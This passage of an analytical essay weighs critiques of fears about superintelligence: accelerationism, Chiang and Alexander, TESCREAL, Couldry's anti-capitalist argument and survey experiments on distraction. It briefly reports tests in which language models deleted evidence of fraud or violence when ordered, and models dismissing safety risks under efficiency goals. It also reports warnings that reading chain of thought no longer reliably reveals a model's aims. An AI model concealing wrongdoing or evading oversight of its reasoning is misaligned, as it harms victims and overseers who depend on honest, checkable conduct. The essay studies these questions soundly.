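*Why We Fear AI* argues for a more modest version of Marx's idea. It says the will behind an oil company's machinery is just that of its executives and shareholders, but an odd kind of will, because markets and share prices leave none of them free to choose otherwise. That is true of many executives but too strong as a general rule. Craigslist's owners passed up a great deal of money for years, which they could do because they controlled the company.

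Land's description would fit better if AI replaced most workers. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, points out that capitalism has so far been "built out of humans". If it were built mostly out of AI, people could lose their economic importance in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, whether or not capital has goals.

### Left-wing and optimistic accelerationists

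About forty years after *Anti-Oedipus*, the theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" as a criticism. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted it for a left-wing programme. Their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" argued that the left should stop retreating into small local protests and should take over capitalism's technology for other ends. One of their models was Cybersyn, a network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to help manage state factories by computer.

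Land thinks technological acceleration and capitalism can't be separated, because anything that can sustain the acceleration must by its nature be capital. This makes the claim true by definition. The Soviet Union industrialized very quickly in the 1930s without private factory owners or a stock market, and caused terrible suffering in the process. Land would have to say either that this wasn't acceleration or that Soviet planning was a form of capital, in which case his theory is no longer about markets.

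The artist and writer Patricia Reed, a more sympathetic critic, asked who or what was supposed to do the accelerating. In her essay for Mackay and Avanessian, she complained that the manifesto had no place for the public, and that without popular support its programme might look like a dictatorship of technicians.

Another movement, effective accelerationism, spread among technologists online from 2022. The best-known statement of a similar outlook is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He named Land as one of the movement's patron saints but took the opposite view of humanity. He argued that the "techno-capital machine" serves people and that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

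Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the benefit from new technology. That is good evidence that people gained from capitalism in the second half of the twentieth century. But they gained mostly through lower prices, which helped them because they had wages to spend. The estimate can't show who would benefit if machines did nearly all the work.

### Silicon Valley's own image

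The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published his version of the critical argument, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, in December 2017. It starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that so many technologists find this believable because they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", an AI that behaves as technology start-ups would like to, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly.

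Chiang thought that companies, like the imaginary AI, lack insight, the ability to step back and ask if their course of action is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have it, but they work in a system where they are expected to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. Chiang wanted companies to recognize the effects of their behaviour, but he didn't want to abolish capitalism. He was much more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

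The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and a future AI would have much in common, since both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he denied that this resemblance refutes the risk from AI. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't mean engineers will never build a fusion plant. He also distrusted the charge of projection because anyone can make it about anything. For example, many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but it would be absurd to argue that the warnings are really about Hollywood.

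Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. They were partly right, since most of Chiang's essay would still hold if superintelligence turned out to be extremely dangerous. But Alexander's objection does apply to Chiang's claim that fears of superintelligence reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not necessarily a real threat.

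Chiang also made two direct arguments against the fear. One was that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as easily turn out to be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that proves obscure theorems forever. Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental convergence is an answer to this, since even a mathematician might want more computing power than people would willingly give it.

Chiang also argued that an AI clever enough to outwit everyone should be clever enough to question its goal. But an agent can know that an action is wrong and still take it. In Rivasseau's tests, language models usually discussed the fraud or violence before they deleted the evidence of it. They could describe what was wrong with the order but obeyed it anyway. Chiang says something similar about executives.

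### Whose idea was it?

Critics of the fear of AI claim that the fear is false, that its origin is suspect, or that it draws attention away from more urgent problems. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence. To show that the fear is false, a critic has to find a fault in the reasoning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) tries to do this by re-examining the chain that leads from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. Facts about AI can support or weaken each link. For example, METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is some evidence for the first link.

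The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus on the origins of the race to create artificial general intelligence. Their 2024 paper coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which hopes to transform human beings through technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres, a former longtermist, explained in a conversation published by Truthdig, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the two needed the acronym because listing every movement each influential person belonged to had made the paper unmanageable.

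Gebru and Torres trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They think those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone. Torres has called the two sides' visions of the future "more or less identical" (DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they also argue that companies can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm.

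This history can explain why certain people find an idea attractive, but it can't show that the idea is wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers who reject his views on heredity still use. An idea's origins matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw, so readers have to rely partly on the judgement of the people who saw it, and can reasonably ask what those people stand to gain.

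Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system with a defined job, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should and shouldn't do. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose. Many people who worry about superintelligence would agree, so the two camps are closer on this question than either usually admits.

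*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) responds to a cruder version of the suspicion, that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms or get regulators to ban smaller rivals. Alexander points out that people outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Alexander says most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

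Alexander also shows that company leaders were worried about superintelligence before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about its dangers in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate on safety.

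This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but weaker evidence about what they do with it now. Even if Amodei was sincere in 2013, he now heads Anthropic, a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and could prefer the safety rules that suit it best. Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence about whether he does than his sincerity is. Some of Alexander's outsiders are also not complete outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the risks, though after that he had less to gain from exaggerating them.

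### Accepting the danger and blaming profit

Unlike Chiang, the sociologist Nick Couldry accepts that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he says the fears that made news in September 2026 "were not hype". He bases this on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who warned that models may soon direct their own improvement. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was losing its ability to check a model's aims by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

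Couldry thinks this should have been reason enough to stop. Pachocki proposed only to pace the work, arguing that self-improvement was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry sees that reply as a symptom and says "the disease is capitalism". He argues that a powerful technology will inevitably conflict with human life when people develop it almost entirely for profit, national economic competition and efficiency.

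Pachocki's reply shows competition affecting a decision about safety, but the profit motive can explain only part of the danger. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it hurries, and a 6 per cent chance if it spends two more years on testing. Competition would then account for four of the ten percentage points. A public laboratory with no shareholders would still face the other six, because its researchers wouldn't know how to check a model's aims reliably either.

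Governments also take enormous risks without seeking profit. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Couldry's own list of motives includes national competition and efficiency, which exist in every economic system. In So's experiment, telling models to maximize efficiency made them dismiss safety risks at least as often as telling them to maximize profit did.

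Private companies can also restrain themselves. Couldry acknowledges that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned release, but he doubts that companies will keep making such decisions as the money at stake grows.

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) try to distinguish technical faults from problems caused by capitalism. They agree with Couldry that outdated economic and political systems influence how people develop and use AI more than anything else does, and they want deep reforms. But a model that mixes up facts has a technical fault that a change of owner would not repair. The distinction is useful because ownership laws and better methods of reading a model's aims are both worth having, and neither can replace the other.

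Some critics on the left consider other dangers of AI worse than loss of control. Akrawi (2026), in *The silent bomb*, calls loss of control the tip of the iceberg and considers it more serious that companies use AI to steer the attention and beliefs of billions of people. Such harms are the most likely to be neglected if people worry only about extinction.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

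A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its argument depends on the assumption that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying about one danger makes them worry less about another. Researchers can test this assumption much more easily than claims about superintelligence or anyone's hidden motives.

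*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

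Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential threats made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If people had only a limited amount of concern to divide among risks, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings changed compared with the control group.

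| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood in the next ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because about three would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed the threshold and disappeared in the larger June experiment.

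In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. A few alarming headlines therefore don't seem to make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines.

Surveys also can't show how limited resources are divided. A participant can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. A parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction has only six left, however much its members care about everything else. Research grants and newspaper front pages are limited in the same way. Gebru's complaint is mostly of this kind. In her conversation with Torres, she said that people with these beliefs had come to dominate AI funding and were in effect preventing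 her from doing her job, which no survey of the public can confirm or refute.

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction has not drawn resources away from work on present harms either. Many of the forum's users work on existential risk, so an independent count would be more convincing. Researchers could compare the number of hearings, grants and new rules on harms such as bias and surveillance before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became much more prominent.

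More recent work suggests that warnings of extinction may have a different weakness. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages about AI on the public. They report that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The study came before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which drew far more attention to the risk of extinction than most campaigns had. It is too early to tell whether that attention will last.

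Worries about AI can also reinforce one another, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Couldry, for example, begins his essay with the danger of extinction and goes on to condemn AI companies for training their models on other people's work, so a reader who came for the first subject also learns about the second. Some remedies also address more than one worry. An independent auditor with access to a company's models could look for both racial bias and signs of deception, although the auditor's time is limited.
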